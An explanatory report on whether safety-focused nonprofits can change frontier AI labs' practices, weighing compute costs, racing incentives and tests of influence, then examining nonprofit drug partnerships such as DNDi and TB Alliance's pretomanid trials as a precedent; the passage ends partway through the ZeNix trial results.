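# Can nonprofit labs shape frontier AI by building safer alternatives?

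## The question, and what would count as influence

Some nonprofits try to make AI safer by building models, training methods or tests that they hope frontier labs will adopt. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safety-focused alternative is a model, method or tool that its makers built mainly to be safer than what companies now use, and that they offer to those companies or their customers.

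Several organisations have tried this in different ways. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and became a frontier lab. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero to build an AI without goals of its own. EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publish models and tools for anyone to copy. METR tests other developers' models and proposes rules for handling the dangerous ones. It is harder to tell whether any of them has changed what frontier labs do than whether their work is good, because the labs are competing hard with one another and have no obligation to listen.

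### Why a leading model costs so much

A general AI model is a very large neural network, a web of simple calculating units with connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training sets the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Developers collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

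Companies pay for more computing power because it has so far produced better models fairly reliably. They also spend a great deal on work that never reaches the public. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and other work.

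This is partly good news for a small organisation. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower can save some of it by reading publications, picking up rumours or training on the outputs of leading models. We would then expect followers to spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu checked this with two Chinese companies. MiniMax's share was about 23 percent, compared with OpenAI's 10 percent, but Z.ai's was 12 percent, hardly different from OpenAI's, so the saving is plausible but not proven.

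The sums have since grown much larger. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. MiniMax's research computing budget for a year, $141 million, would cover little more than a day of that spending. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, operating expenses of $17.5 billion and future spending commitments of about $895 billion, most of them for computing and infrastructure. Staff are an obstacle too. In an earlier Epoch AI analysis, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a model, and a nonprofit has to hire from the same small pool of people.

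### What a nonprofit may do with its income

A nonprofit may charge for what it makes, run a surplus, pay its staff well and even own a company. But it may not hand the surplus to owners, founders or donors, and must put it back into its stated purpose.

A nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself, because a share would be a claim on profits that nobody may receive. This is a serious handicap in frontier AI, where development requires so much outside capital. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the largest labs' building plans at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits, and outside capital has to fill much of the gap. A nonprofit can rely on gifts, grants and fees, or it can set up a company beneath it that takes investment and accept the pressures investors bring. But without shareholders of its own, it is freer to give away its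 best method or shelve a model that would have sold.

### Why companies might spend too little on safety

That freedom matters only if companies do too little on their own. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, gives the standard reasons for thinking they do.

Some of the harm from an unsafe product falls on people who didn't buy it. One example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as drivers. Drivers will pay extra for good brakes, but pedestrians pay the carmaker nothing, so it has less reason to protect them than society would like. Economists call such harm a negative externality. With AI, those harmed can be the victims of a faked sexual image or, at the extreme, everyone. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1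 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has warned its investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Caution also takes time, and competitors may use that time to get ahead. The company that arrives first can lock in customers and gather scarce chips and researchers. Each company might prefer that all of them test carefully, but still hurry because it cannot count on the others to do so. Askell and colleagues admit that this depends on a real advantage in going first, and that in many industries latecomers do better. In AI, being ahead does seem to bring in more revenue. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms, whose models trail the best American ones, earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, though other factors, such as lower prices, may explain some of that gap.

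Safety research has a further problem of its own, which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. One company bears the cost of a safety measure while everyone shares the benefit, so each company is tempted to wait for another to pay.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify these forces. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three, but each counts only its own loss, and a lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule set in the three labs' joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance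 of catastrophe along the way would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments that Gan borrows from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so those percentages aren't forecasts. The more interesting result is that wanting money sooner doesn't fully explain why the labs race. At racing speed, one more month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 0.083. A lab that only wanted its money sooner and ignored the harm to its rivals would accept the delay for a cut of 0.0075. It races anyway, so in the model the fear of losing the lead has to explain the difference. This result is partly built in, since Gan sets the pull of the prize at whatever strength makes the labs race at the assumed speed. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the prize accounts for less.

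One comparison in the paper is discouraging for anyone offering labs a safer method. If every lab raised the safety share of its computing power from 5 percent to 25 and nobody slowed down, the 75 percent would drop only to 53.6. But Gan holds the yield of safety research constant, so a nonprofit that found a much better method, rather than persuading labs to spend more on existing ones, could lower the figure further. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that can race or hold back, gives some further reason for hope. When the danger is moderate, both racing and holding back can be stable, and faster progress in safety favours holding back.

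### The reply: unsafe products lose customers

A company that plans to last has reason to make its products safe. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that buyers who learn a product is dangerous pay less or go elsewhere, that the maker's reputation suffers, and that lawsuits or tighter regulation may follow.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models part of this formally. One company supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking embarrasses the agency, so the agency pays for extra safety training. Competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The supplier may still spend too little, because it cannot charge for all of the benefit that goes to the agencies and their customers.

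Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes, where the reply is weakest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is about right to argue that fierce competition should produce considerable safety spending against many kinds of accident, but that a company gains no reliable edge from guarding against rare and very uncertain disasters. Customers cannot easily tell which of two models is less likely to cause such a disaster.

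This creates a dilemma for nonprofits. A tool that stops chatbots from giving bad advice will find buyers, but companies would probably have built something like it themselves. A tool that guards against rare catastrophes fills a real gap but has no obvious buyer.

### Five ways a small organisation could change what companies do

1. Companies or their customers use its product. People look things up in Wikipedia, which a charity runs, and no longer buy an encyclopaedia.
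2. Companies copy its method without using its product. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt, and drivers who have never sat in a Volvo now wear one.
3. Its proposal becomes custom. A manufacturer gains little from departing from the standard USB connector, to take an example from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), because the result would not fit most devices.
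4. A government requires it. Electronics makers gave up lead solder, OpenAI notes in the same piece, because they could not otherwise sell in the European Union.
5. Competition from it forces a response. A supermarket cuts its prices when a discount shop opens across the road, even if most of its customers would have stayed.

These kinds of influence require very different resources from a nonprofit. To be a competitive threat to a frontier lab, it needs a product nearly as good as the lab's, which now means raising billions. A few dozen people can develop a method or propose a rule. Rules that bind everyone also address the fear of falling behind, which a sale to one company does not. In Gan's model, when a single lab slows to the safer pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

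Labs could in principle agree on such rules among themselves, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that American competition law may deter them, since an agreement between rivals to delay a product can look like a cartel. Each lab can at least adopt an outside body's proposal on its own.

### How to tell influence from good publicity

Downloads, citations and speaking invitations show that people noticed a nonprofit's work. Adoption is a stricter standard, met when a company, government or health system regularly uses something the nonprofit made or proposed. Five questions help to assess claims of influence.

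A nonprofit lab's influence depends on what others adopt from it and who they are. A company may adopt a whole testing procedure or only its vocabulary. University researchers and small firms are worth having as users, but changing how frontier labs work requires adoption by a frontier lab, or by a government that can bind one.

If a company delays a release or gives up revenue because of a rule, the rule has clearly had some force. A signature alone can be much weaker evidence. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, and Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before because each lab still gains as much from hurrying. Signing it is therefore weak evidence that a company changed its plans. Still, a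 small sacrifice is not a fault in itself, since the best thing a nonprofit could offer would be a safer method that companies could adopt without giving up much.

One test of influence is whether the change lasts. A company can drop a voluntary practice when a rival pulls ahead or when the next model makes the practice expensive. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well the labs' voluntary safety measures work over the long run.

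The hardest question is whether a change would have happened anyway. A nonprofit's counterfactual influence is the part of a change that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without it. Customers may have been about to demand the same thing, or a company may already have been developing it. Sometimes an accident prompts the change, as when the American nuclear industry created and paid for its own safety inspector after Three Mile Island. Nobody can rerun history without the nonprofit, so the answer has to come from dates, what companies were doing beforehand and the reasons they gave, and it will usually be a matter of degree.

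Medicine has a longer record for testing these questions. Product development partnerships, nonprofits that coordinate companies, universities and funders to develop drugs, have existed for decades, and health authorities' guidelines and prescriptions show fairly clearly which drugs doctors adopted. The lessons may not carry over to frontier AI, because these partnerships work mostly on diseases where companies see no profit, whereas frontier AI companies are competing for enormous profits.

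## How nonprofit drug partnerships work, and who pays for them

Drug companies recover the cost of research by selling new drugs at high prices while patents keep competitors away. This doesn't work for neglected diseases, because most patients are too poor for sales to cover that cost. Sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies in Africa, is almost always fatal without treatment. Yet in the late 1990s doctors still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one in 20 patients. The maker of a safer treatment had stopped producing it in 1995 because it earned too little, as Anderson (2026) recounts in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*.

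Governments did little to fill the gap. *New Drugs for Neglected Diseases* (2004) reports that they gave these diseases low priority and preferred research with commercial prospects. Product development partnerships formed in response, and by 2004 there were at least 25. Most have no laboratories of their own and rely on the companies and universities they coordinate. One of the first came out of a 1994 conference on an HIV vaccine that the Rockefeller Foundation held in Bellagio, Italy. The participants envisioned a small, temporary secretariat. The partnership now has more than 170 employees and also works on tuberculosis and Ebola vaccines, according to So, Woo and Helble in *Enabling product development partnerships to bring forward the next generation*.

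They multiplied then partly because money was available. Taylor and Smith (2020), in *Product Development Partnerships*, point to unprecedented funding for global health, some of it from philanthropists, as well as the burden of disease and advances in science.

### How a partnership runs a project

A partnership starts by writing a target product profile, which describes the product it wants. The profile might require that the drug work without refrigeration, or that a clinic with no doctor be able to give it. Partnerships also consider price at this stage. When the World Health Organization (WHO) and the nonprofit PATH began developing a vaccine against meningitis A, African governments wanted it for less than 50 cents a dose, and that limit influenced the choice of technology and manufacturer.

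Next the partnership needs a compound, a chemical that might become the drug. Large companies keep libraries of compounds, many of them long abandoned. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a partnership founded in Geneva in 2003, got nearly 60 percent of the compounds it screened between 2012 and 2018 free from companies or universities, according to So and colleagues. Because a partnership's mandate is to find a treatment, it can compare candidates from several organisations and drop the weak ones, whereas a company usually backs its own. Vieira, Kimmitt and colleagues interviewed people at a dozen nonprofit research organisations for *Advancing Innovation and Access to Medicines*, and several described themselves as honest brokers who could see everybody's data.

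Laboratory and animal tests follow, then three rounds of human trials, each larger than the last. The partnership hires universities, hospitals and companies to do this work and can replace any that don't deliver. It often has to train staff at trial sites in poor countries first. It also supplies things a company would struggle to get alone, such as stored samples from patients with a rare infection.

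The partnership then needs a manufacturer. A patent owner can grant a non-exclusive licence, which lets a company make the drug while leaving the owner free to license others. The meningitis project got the technology it needed through such licences, and the Serum Institute of India made the vaccine. For a combination malaria drug, DNDi worked with Farmanguinhos, a Brazilian state manufacturer, which later transferred the production process to the Indian company Cipla. Having two manufacturers means patients do not depend on one company staying solvent and willing to supply the drug.

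Because grants have already paid for the research, the price of the drug does not have to. *WIPO Re:Search* describes this as uncoupling the cost of research from the price of medicines. In practice, the partnership covers part of a company's early costs, and in return the company agrees to charge less in poorer countries. The two can also split the commercial rights by country. In 2017 the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP) secured the rights to a new gonorrhoea drug, zoliflodacin, in up to 168 countries, while the company Entasis kept them in the rest of the world.

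The bargain worked for the meningitis vaccine MenAfriVac. It sold at the target price, governments across the part of Africa where meningitis is common adopted it, and cases fell steeply. GeneXpert had more mixed results. This machine diagnoses tuberculosis, and detects resistance to one of the main drugs against it, within about two hours. Public funders and FIND, a partnership for diagnostic tests, put at least $250 million into developing the machine and its tests, and FIND helped poorer countries take it up. But the manufacturer, Cepheid, charged $9.98 for each disposable cartridge, and an outside analysis estimated that each cost $4.64 to make. Health systems had paid $17,000 for each machine, which takes only Cepheid's cartridges, so they could not easily switch. Cepheid initially charged nearly $20 for each Covid-19 test. According to So and colleagues, the original deal was to blame.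 A partnership has the most bargaining power before it hands over the money, and terms it doesn't demand then are hard to get later.

### Fexinidazole and acoziborole

DNDi's first improvement on melarsoprol combined two existing drugs, nifurtimox and eflornithine, and WHO recommended it in 2009. The combination was safe and effective but hard to deliver where people catch sleeping sickness. Patients needed a painful lumbar puncture for diagnosis, then a hospital stay and skilled staff for treatment.

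According to Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks*, DNDi and the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute began searching the French company Sanofi's compound library for a sleeping sickness drug in 2005. They found fexinidazole, discovered in 1978 by a company that later merged with Sanofi. DNDi ran the clinical trials, while Sanofi obtained approval in the countries where the disease occurs and manufactured the drug. Europe's medicines regulator endorsed it in 2018. Patients take it by mouth once a day for ten days and do not need a lumbar puncture. Sanofi donates the drug to WHO, which arranges distribution, so patients do not depend on shops or private pharmacies to stock it.

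Sanofi opened its library, spent staff time on registration, and makes a drug it gives away. It probably lost few sales, since companies had seen too little money in such molecules to develop them. Such a small commercial sacrifice is weak evidence that DNDi changed how Sanofi does business. The evidence that DNDi changed outcomes for patients is much stronger. Fexinidazole had existed for 27 years before the 2005 search, and its owners had not turned it into a treatment. Taylor and Smith, who studied three partnerships working on sleeping sickness in people and livestock, doubted that the new tests and treatments would have arrived without the partnerships.

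A weakness of donation is that supply depends on one company's willingness to continue, as patients learned in 1995 when a manufacturer lost interest.

In June 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered a simpler successor, acoziborole, also from DNDi and Sanofi, which cures the disease with a single dose of tablets. A health worker can watch the patient swallow the whole treatment, so patients can't drop out partway through, as they could with the earlier ten-day course.

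### The money

Vieira and colleagues report that partnerships received $553 million in 2018. That was 13.5 percent of the $4.07 billion the world spent on neglected-disease research, and 0.3 percent of the roughly $181 billion spent on all drug research. Between 2007 and 2018, the partnerships received a total of $6.6 billion, about two thirds of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

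The Gates Foundation gave 52 percent of the money in those years, the United States 18 percent and Britain 11 percent. Funding was similarly concentrated from 2017 to 2021, when five funders provided 83 percent, according to So and colleagues. The people the drugs are for have less say. Fewer than a quarter of the board members at the ten best-funded partnerships came from low- and middle-income countries.

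Funding for the partnerships has since declined, falling in 2023 for the fifth year in a row. The main source is G-FINDER, an annual survey of research funders. Its report on 2023, Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), records a drop of $16 million, or 5 percent, to the lowest level since the survey began in 2007. A 5 percent drop of $16 million implies that about $300 million was left. That was roughly 7 percent of all neglected-disease research money, and the partnerships' share had nearly halved in five years.

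British aid cuts account for only part of the fall in partnership funding. The Gates Foundation spent more on neglected-disease research in 2023 than in any year since 2009, but its grants to partnerships remained more than $100 million below their 2018 level. The foundation had provided half of the partnerships' funding, and it was now also running an alternative to them, its own nonprofit developer, the Gates Medical Research Institute. Much of the foundation's new money went to the institute's trials of a tuberculosis vaccine.

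The figures after 2023 are mostly worse. Total funding for neglected-disease research fell by nearly $97 million in 2024, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa*. The Gates Foundation cut its partnership grants by nearly a quarter that year, although Britain raised its own by 55 percent from a low base of $40 million. In 2025 the United States stopped almost all its support for such work, which Devpolicy's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026) calls a significant blow. DNDi cut its research spending by 23 percent the same year. At the 2026 World Health Summit in Berlin, Veronika von Messling of Germany's research ministry called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal" but told them that good work no longer guaranteed funding.

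Long grants give these partnerships some protection. FCDO's *New funding for Global Health Product Development Partnerships* (2026) lists British government awards to ten organisations, including DNDi, that run until March 2028. Peter Beyer, GARDP's deputy director, told Swissinfo that his organisation was not afraid of going under, and the outlet reports that financing for GARDP, DNDi and the Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV) is secure for five years. That security is limited, though, because one of the three has just lost almost a quarter of its research budget.

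These totals differ across publications. Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024), the previous G-FINDER report, gives a lower figure for 2022 than its successor does. Devex's *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases* cites Impact Global Health for a 2023 figure much lower than the one in *Smart Decisions*.

| Source | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 |
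|---|---|---|---|
| Vieira and colleagues | $4.07bn | – | – |
| Policy Cures Research | – | $3.93bn | – |
| Impact Global Health | about $4.8bn | $4.20bn | $4.17bn |
| Devex | $4.7bn | – | $3.7bn |

G-FINDER's figures for the same year differ between editions mainly because of inflation. Each report converts all earlier years into the dollars of its own survey year, so the same spending looks larger in every new edition. The latest edition, which Our World in Data (2026) republishes, uses 2024 dollars. The survey also adds participants and sometimes changes its list of diseases. Devex's figure for 2023 is probably too low for inflation alone to explain. The safest comparisons are therefore between years in one edition, or between shares of a year's total.

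### What the money has bought

The partnerships developed 79 new products between 2010 and 2023, according to Keeping the Promise's *Amid Unprecedented Challenges, PDPs Continue to Develop and Deliver Lifesaving New Medical* (2023). That is the partnerships' own count, and it covers very different kinds of product. Vieira and colleagues compiled an earlier list from the partnerships' websites, and many of its entries are diagnostic tests, or new combinations and children's versions of existing drugs. These can save many lives, but critics had doubted that partnerships could manage anything harder. New molecules are the best test of that doubt, and the chapter names three: fexinidazole, the malaria drug tafenoquine and the tuberculosis drug pretomanid.

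The claims about reach also need care. Keeping the Promise reported 2.4 billion treatments, tests and other tools delivered. GARDP (2026), a press release about the partnerships' work, changes this to 2.4 billion people reached, and So and colleagues also write of people. The two counts are not the same, because a child who gets malaria three times may take three courses of treatment. So and colleagues also observe that the partnerships' annual reports focus on accomplishments and that the partnerships seldom publish outside evaluations.

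Data on health effects are scarcer than product counts. MenAfriVac perhaps has the best record. Impact Global Health notes that the death rate from meningitis fell from 4.66 per 100,000 people in 2010, when countries began using the vaccine widely, to 2.71 in 2021. Other new vaccines also contributed to that fall.

In a 2020 study, which the chapter by Vieira and colleagues summarises, Moon, Vieira and Kimmitt tried to find out whether partnerships are cheaper or faster than companies. They approached 48 nonprofit research initiatives and got figures from eight, covering 83 candidate products. Only the drugs allowed a fair comparison, which left 16 new molecules. They compared these with estimates from Portfolio to Impact, a model of typical commercial costs and times for each stage of development that separates simple new drugs from complex ones.

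| | Nonprofit | Commercial benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, simple new drug | $52 million | $46 million |
| Cost, complex new drug | $54 million | $59 million |
| Time, simple new drug | 9.7 years | 10.9 years |
| Time, complex new drug | 10.9 years | 11.1 years |

The differences are small and point in both directions. With 16 drugs they could easily be chance, and the researchers call their results hypotheses for a larger study to test. They had too little data to compare failure rates, though from their interviews they tentatively guessed that the rates are about equal. The missing data matters a great deal because most candidate drugs fail, so the cost of each success depends heavily on how many failures a developer has to pay for. The sums in the table cover only the direct cost of taking one candidate through every stage, without overheads or the cost of capital. GARDP says in its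 press release that partnerships achieve comparable results more cost-effectively than companies do, which may be true, but this study cannot establish it.

In the interviews, people at the nonprofits said they lost time waiting for grants, making decisions and negotiating for compounds. They saved money through lower overheads and trials in poorer countries. Working on neglected diseases also helped, because where the existing treatment is poor, a modest trial can show that a new one is better. A nonprofit entering a field full of good products would not have that advantage.

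### Why companies joined, and why many left

Half of the partnership projects under way in 2004 involved multinational companies that expected to break even. Most of the others involved small firms that saw a commercial opportunity. Even a modest market was worthwhile for these firms, especially if a partnership provided help with trials and knowledge of the countries where the product would sell.

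A large company's reasons have more to do with reputation. European and Swiss companies above a certain size must report on their social responsibility, and many institutional investors pay attention to the Access to Medicine Index, which ranks 20 of the largest drugmakers on what they do for poorer countries. If a company supplies a drug free for a partnership's trial in an unusual group of patients, the results may also help it win approval for a wider use.

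Vieira and colleagues think these partnerships are possible at all because they work on diseases with no commercial potential, so a company that shares its compounds gives up no profit. They expect collaboration to be far harder to arrange in fields where the first to make a breakthrough would earn a fortune, and frontier AI is such a field.

Drug companies can also leave these partnerships easily because they have little at stake. Swissinfo reports that DNDi had 15 pharmaceutical partners in 2015 and now has five. Several large companies have given up research on infectious diseases because the returns were poor. AstraZeneca closed the unit that discovered zoliflodacin, and the drug moved to a spin-off, Entasis, from which GARDP obtained its rights. Drugmakers' spending on neglected-disease research fell by nearly a quarter, from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024.

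A loss of interest does not explain all of the decline. Company spending rose for two years before falling again in 2023, and one large cause of that fall was that a developer dropped its HIV vaccine after it failed two trials. Meanwhile, multinationals spent more than ever on neglected tropical diseases, mostly because of drugs for dengue, which a warming climate is bringing closer to rich countries. The companies' priorities seem to have followed the market all along. Novartis is a partial exception. It worked with MMV to develop the first malaria treatment for newborns, which WHO cleared for international purchase in April 2026.

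Laurent Fraisse, DNDi's research director, partly blames the index. He says that a company can earn credit by donating drugs it already makes, which is much cheaper than discovering new ones. The foundation behind the index replies that it assesses research separately and that donations do not make up for a lack of it. The partnerships lose expertise as well as money, because much of the world's knowledge of these diseases is inside companies. A partnership without laboratories has to look elsewhere, but universities have less capacity and commercial research contractors are expensive. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* (2025) counts only two drugs that nonprofits developed outside the usual arrangement with a pharmaceutical company: moxidectin, for river blindness, and pretomanid.

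Against this background, DNDi, GARDP and MMV signed an agreement on 8 June 2026. News reports call it an alliance, but its wording is cautious. The three will explore how to pool expertise and resources, mainly in research, and will lobby governments together. The practical parts build on earlier cooperation. DNDi and GARDP, which began as a DNDi project, have shared office functions since 2016. They also run a joint team that works out how to manufacture drugs at scale, knowledge that industrial partners used to supply. DNDi and MMV have added a shared platform for getting drugs through regulators. This cooperation may save money, but it does not replace the compound libraries of ten companies that have left the field.

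### Did the rest of the industry change?

Vieira and colleagues admire the partnerships but conclude that their influence outside their own niche has been limited. If the model were spreading, we would expect new partnerships in other fields, and they found one recent example, GARDP. They also found that one existing partnership, DNDi, had moved well beyond neglected diseases, with projects on Covid-19 and on hepatitis C, where companies do make large profits. The model's position looked uncertain even within neglected diseases, since the Gates Foundation had created its own research institute in 2018 to work on diseases that partnerships it funded were already tackling. They write that partnerships "have treated only one symptom" of a system that needs broader reform.

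Their explanation is that governments and companies treat neglected diseases as a market failure, and therefore assume that the market works well for everything else. A partnership then looks like charity, and nobody in the main business feels any need to copy it. The authors think this is a mistake, because rich countries also have high prices and drugs that barely improve on old ones. They may be right, but their account of why companies cooperate suggests a simpler reason. Companies tolerated the partnerships because their profits weren't at risk, and an organisation that doesn't threaten profits puts little pressure on anyone to change.

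The chapter dates from the Covid-19 pandemic, and a later agreement could soften its verdict. In May 2025, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, whose Article 9.5 requires countries to have policies on attaching access conditions, such as terms on price or supply, when they fund research on pandemic products. Partnerships have been writing such conditions into contracts for two decades, and *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (DNDi, 2026) offers DNDi's clauses as a model. If governments adopt them, a practice developed by nonprofits would start to bind mainstream drug companies. However, Article 9.5 owes much to public anger over who got Covid-19 vaccines first, so DNDi could more easily claim credit for the wording of the conditions than for the requirement to have a policy on them.

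## Pretomanid: a nonprofit tuberculosis drug that became standard treatment

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, and a six-month course of cheap antibiotics cures most patients. Some strains survive the two most important of these drugs, rifampicin and isoniazid. For many years, patients with such strains needed at least 18 months of treatment, including months of injections. These injections carried a serious risk of hearing damage, according to *Recent advances in tuberculosis treatment*. *World Health Organization recommendations on the treatment of drug-resistant tuberculosis, 2020 update* (Mirzayev, Viney and colleagues, 2021) reports that treatment succeeded for only 57 percent of the patients who started it in 2017.

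By 2024, health programmes were buying enough of a newer six-month course of tablets for about two thirds of the people they treated for resistant tuberculosis. TB Alliance, a product development partnership, had developed pretomanid, the newest drug in the course. *Orchestrating faster access to products of non-profit R&D* (Moon, Vieira and Large, 2026), a study for *BMJ Global Health*, traces how this happened.

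### Testing a combination

TB Alliance licensed pretomanid in 2002 from PathoGenesis, a biotechnology company. Winning a first approval took another 17 years.

Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once, because a single drug leaves behind the bacteria that resist it. So even after a regulator approves a new drug, doctors may need more trials to find out which other drugs to give with it. TB Alliance tried to avoid that delay by testing pretomanid in a fixed combination, known as BPaL, with bedaquiline and linezolid, two drugs that few strains resisted. Moon and colleagues think this approach is one reason BPaL spread faster than bedaquiline and delamanid, two other recent tuberculosis drugs, had.

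The trial that led to approval, Nix-TB, began at three South African sites in 2015. *Bedaquiline, pretomanid and linezolid for treatment of extensively drug resistant* (Conradie, Diacon and colleagues, 2020) reports that it had 109 participants. Most had extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, which also survives several of the reserve drugs. The others had multidrug-resistant tuberculosis and had not responded to treatment or could not tolerate it. About half the participants also had HIV. All of them took BPaL, nearly always for six months. Six months after they finished, the disease had cleared and not come back in 98 of them, or 90 percent. Seven had died.

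Nix-TB had no comparison group. When TB Alliance planned the trial, South African doctors were curing fewer than one in five patients with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, and there was no standard treatment to compare BPaL with. TB Alliance instead decided in advance that the trial would succeed if the low end of the margin of error around the success rate was above 50 percent, and it was 83 percent.

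Linezolid's side effects were the main problem. Nerve damage affected 81 percent of participants, though most cases were mild or moderate, and 48 percent had bone marrow suppression, which reduces the production of blood cells. Only 16 people took the full dose of linezolid for six months without a break or a reduction.

The threshold was also becoming outdated. While Nix-TB was running, doctors had started adding bedaquiline and linezolid, two of the three drugs in BPaL, to the older, longer treatments that BPaL was competing with. In Cape Town, one of the trial sites, the cure rate for extensively resistant disease rose from under 20 percent to 66 percent.

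### Why the American regulator accepted Nix-TB and WHO's experts did not

TB Alliance applied first to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug-resistant tuberculosis is rare in the United States, but other regulators trust the FDA's judgement, and its approval lets poorer countries buy a drug with donors' money.

In June 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 4 to endorse the combination, not pretomanid alone, because nobody adequately understood what each drug contributed, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *US FDA Makes Flexibility Look Routine In TB Drug Review* (2019). The FDA approved pretomanid that August through a special route for antibiotics that treat small groups of patients. The letter in the FDA's *Approval Package* (2019) states that the approval rests on "limited clinical safety and efficacy data". The FDA required TB Alliance to complete further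 studies, including a trial of lower linezolid doses and a study of pretomanid's effect on semen.

The FDA judged Nix-TB against a historical success rate of 50 percent. TB Alliance had supported the comparison with a review of earlier studies, but Aetion's *CDER approved NDA for pretomanid tablets* notes that this review left out studies in which patients took bedaquiline or linezolid. The Treatment Action Group (TAG), a campaign group, objected that American programmes were already successfully treating 78 percent of their patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis. Those patients were probably easier to treat than the ones in Nix-TB, but the objection was fair, because leaving the best available drugs out of a comparison makes a new treatment look better.

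WHO convened its own independent panel in November 2019, which made a harder comparison between the Nix-TB patients and 456 patients in about ten countries who had taken both bedaquiline and linezolid as part of longer treatment, averaging about two years. Treatment succeeded for 88.9 percent of the Nix-TB patients and 82.2 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the analysts estimated that BPaL multiplied the odds of success by 1.2, but the margin of error ran from 0.5 to 3.1, so BPaL might have halved the odds or tripled them.

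The result depends heavily on which patients Nix-TB is compared with. *Pretomanid with bedaquiline and linezolid for drug-resistant TB* compared it with 86 patients who had extensively resistant disease and had taken bedaquiline and linezolid in other combinations, of whom only 65 percent had a favourable outcome. Patients were not randomly assigned to treatments in either comparison, so differences between them could explain part of a gap in outcomes or hide one.

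Even an equal success rate would have been valuable, since BPaL took about a quarter of the time. WHO's panel acknowledged the good results but worried about side effects, signs of harm to male fertility in animals, and the trial's small size and single-country setting. It rated the certainty of the evidence "very low". In mid-2020 WHO therefore recommended BPaL only for operational research, in which health services give a treatment under study conditions and record what happens. Outside such research, doctors could use it as a last resort. The recommendation covered only 10,000 to 12,000 people a year.

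The FDA and WHO disagreed mainly because they were deciding different things. The FDA had to decide whether a few American patients with almost no alternatives should be able to get the drug, while WHO had to decide whether health services worldwide should give it routinely, including to patients who could take something else.

Some of the people Moon and colleagues interviewed thought TB Alliance could have got the wider recommendation sooner by running a larger randomised trial in several countries. Such a trial would have cost much more and might have delayed the first approval. TB Alliance could also have applied first to a regulator in a country with a lot of tuberculosis, but approval there would not have made the drug eligible for donor funding. WHO also had no formal procedure for telling developers what evidence it wanted, and published guidance on this only in December 2024.

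### The trials that changed WHO's advice

TB Alliance started looking for a safer dose of linezolid in 2017, before either body ruled on BPaL. Its ZeNix trial randomly assigned 181 people in South Africa, Russia, Georgia and Moldova to one of four linezolid schedules, all taken with bedaquiline and pretomanid.

| Linezolid per day | Favourable outcome | Nerve damage | Linezolid reduced, paused or stopped |
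|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 mg for 26 weeks | 93% | 38% | 51% |
| 1,200 mg for 9 weeks | 89% | 24% | 30% |
| 600 mg for 26 weeks | 91% | 24% | 13% |
| 600 mg for 9 weeks | 84% | 13% | 13% |

With about 45 people in each group, the differences in success could be due to chance. The researchers preferred 600 milligrams for 26 weeks, which seemed to keep almost all of the benefit with far fewer interruptions. But because everyone in ZeNix took some version of BPaL, the trial could not show whether BPaL was better than the treatments countries already used.

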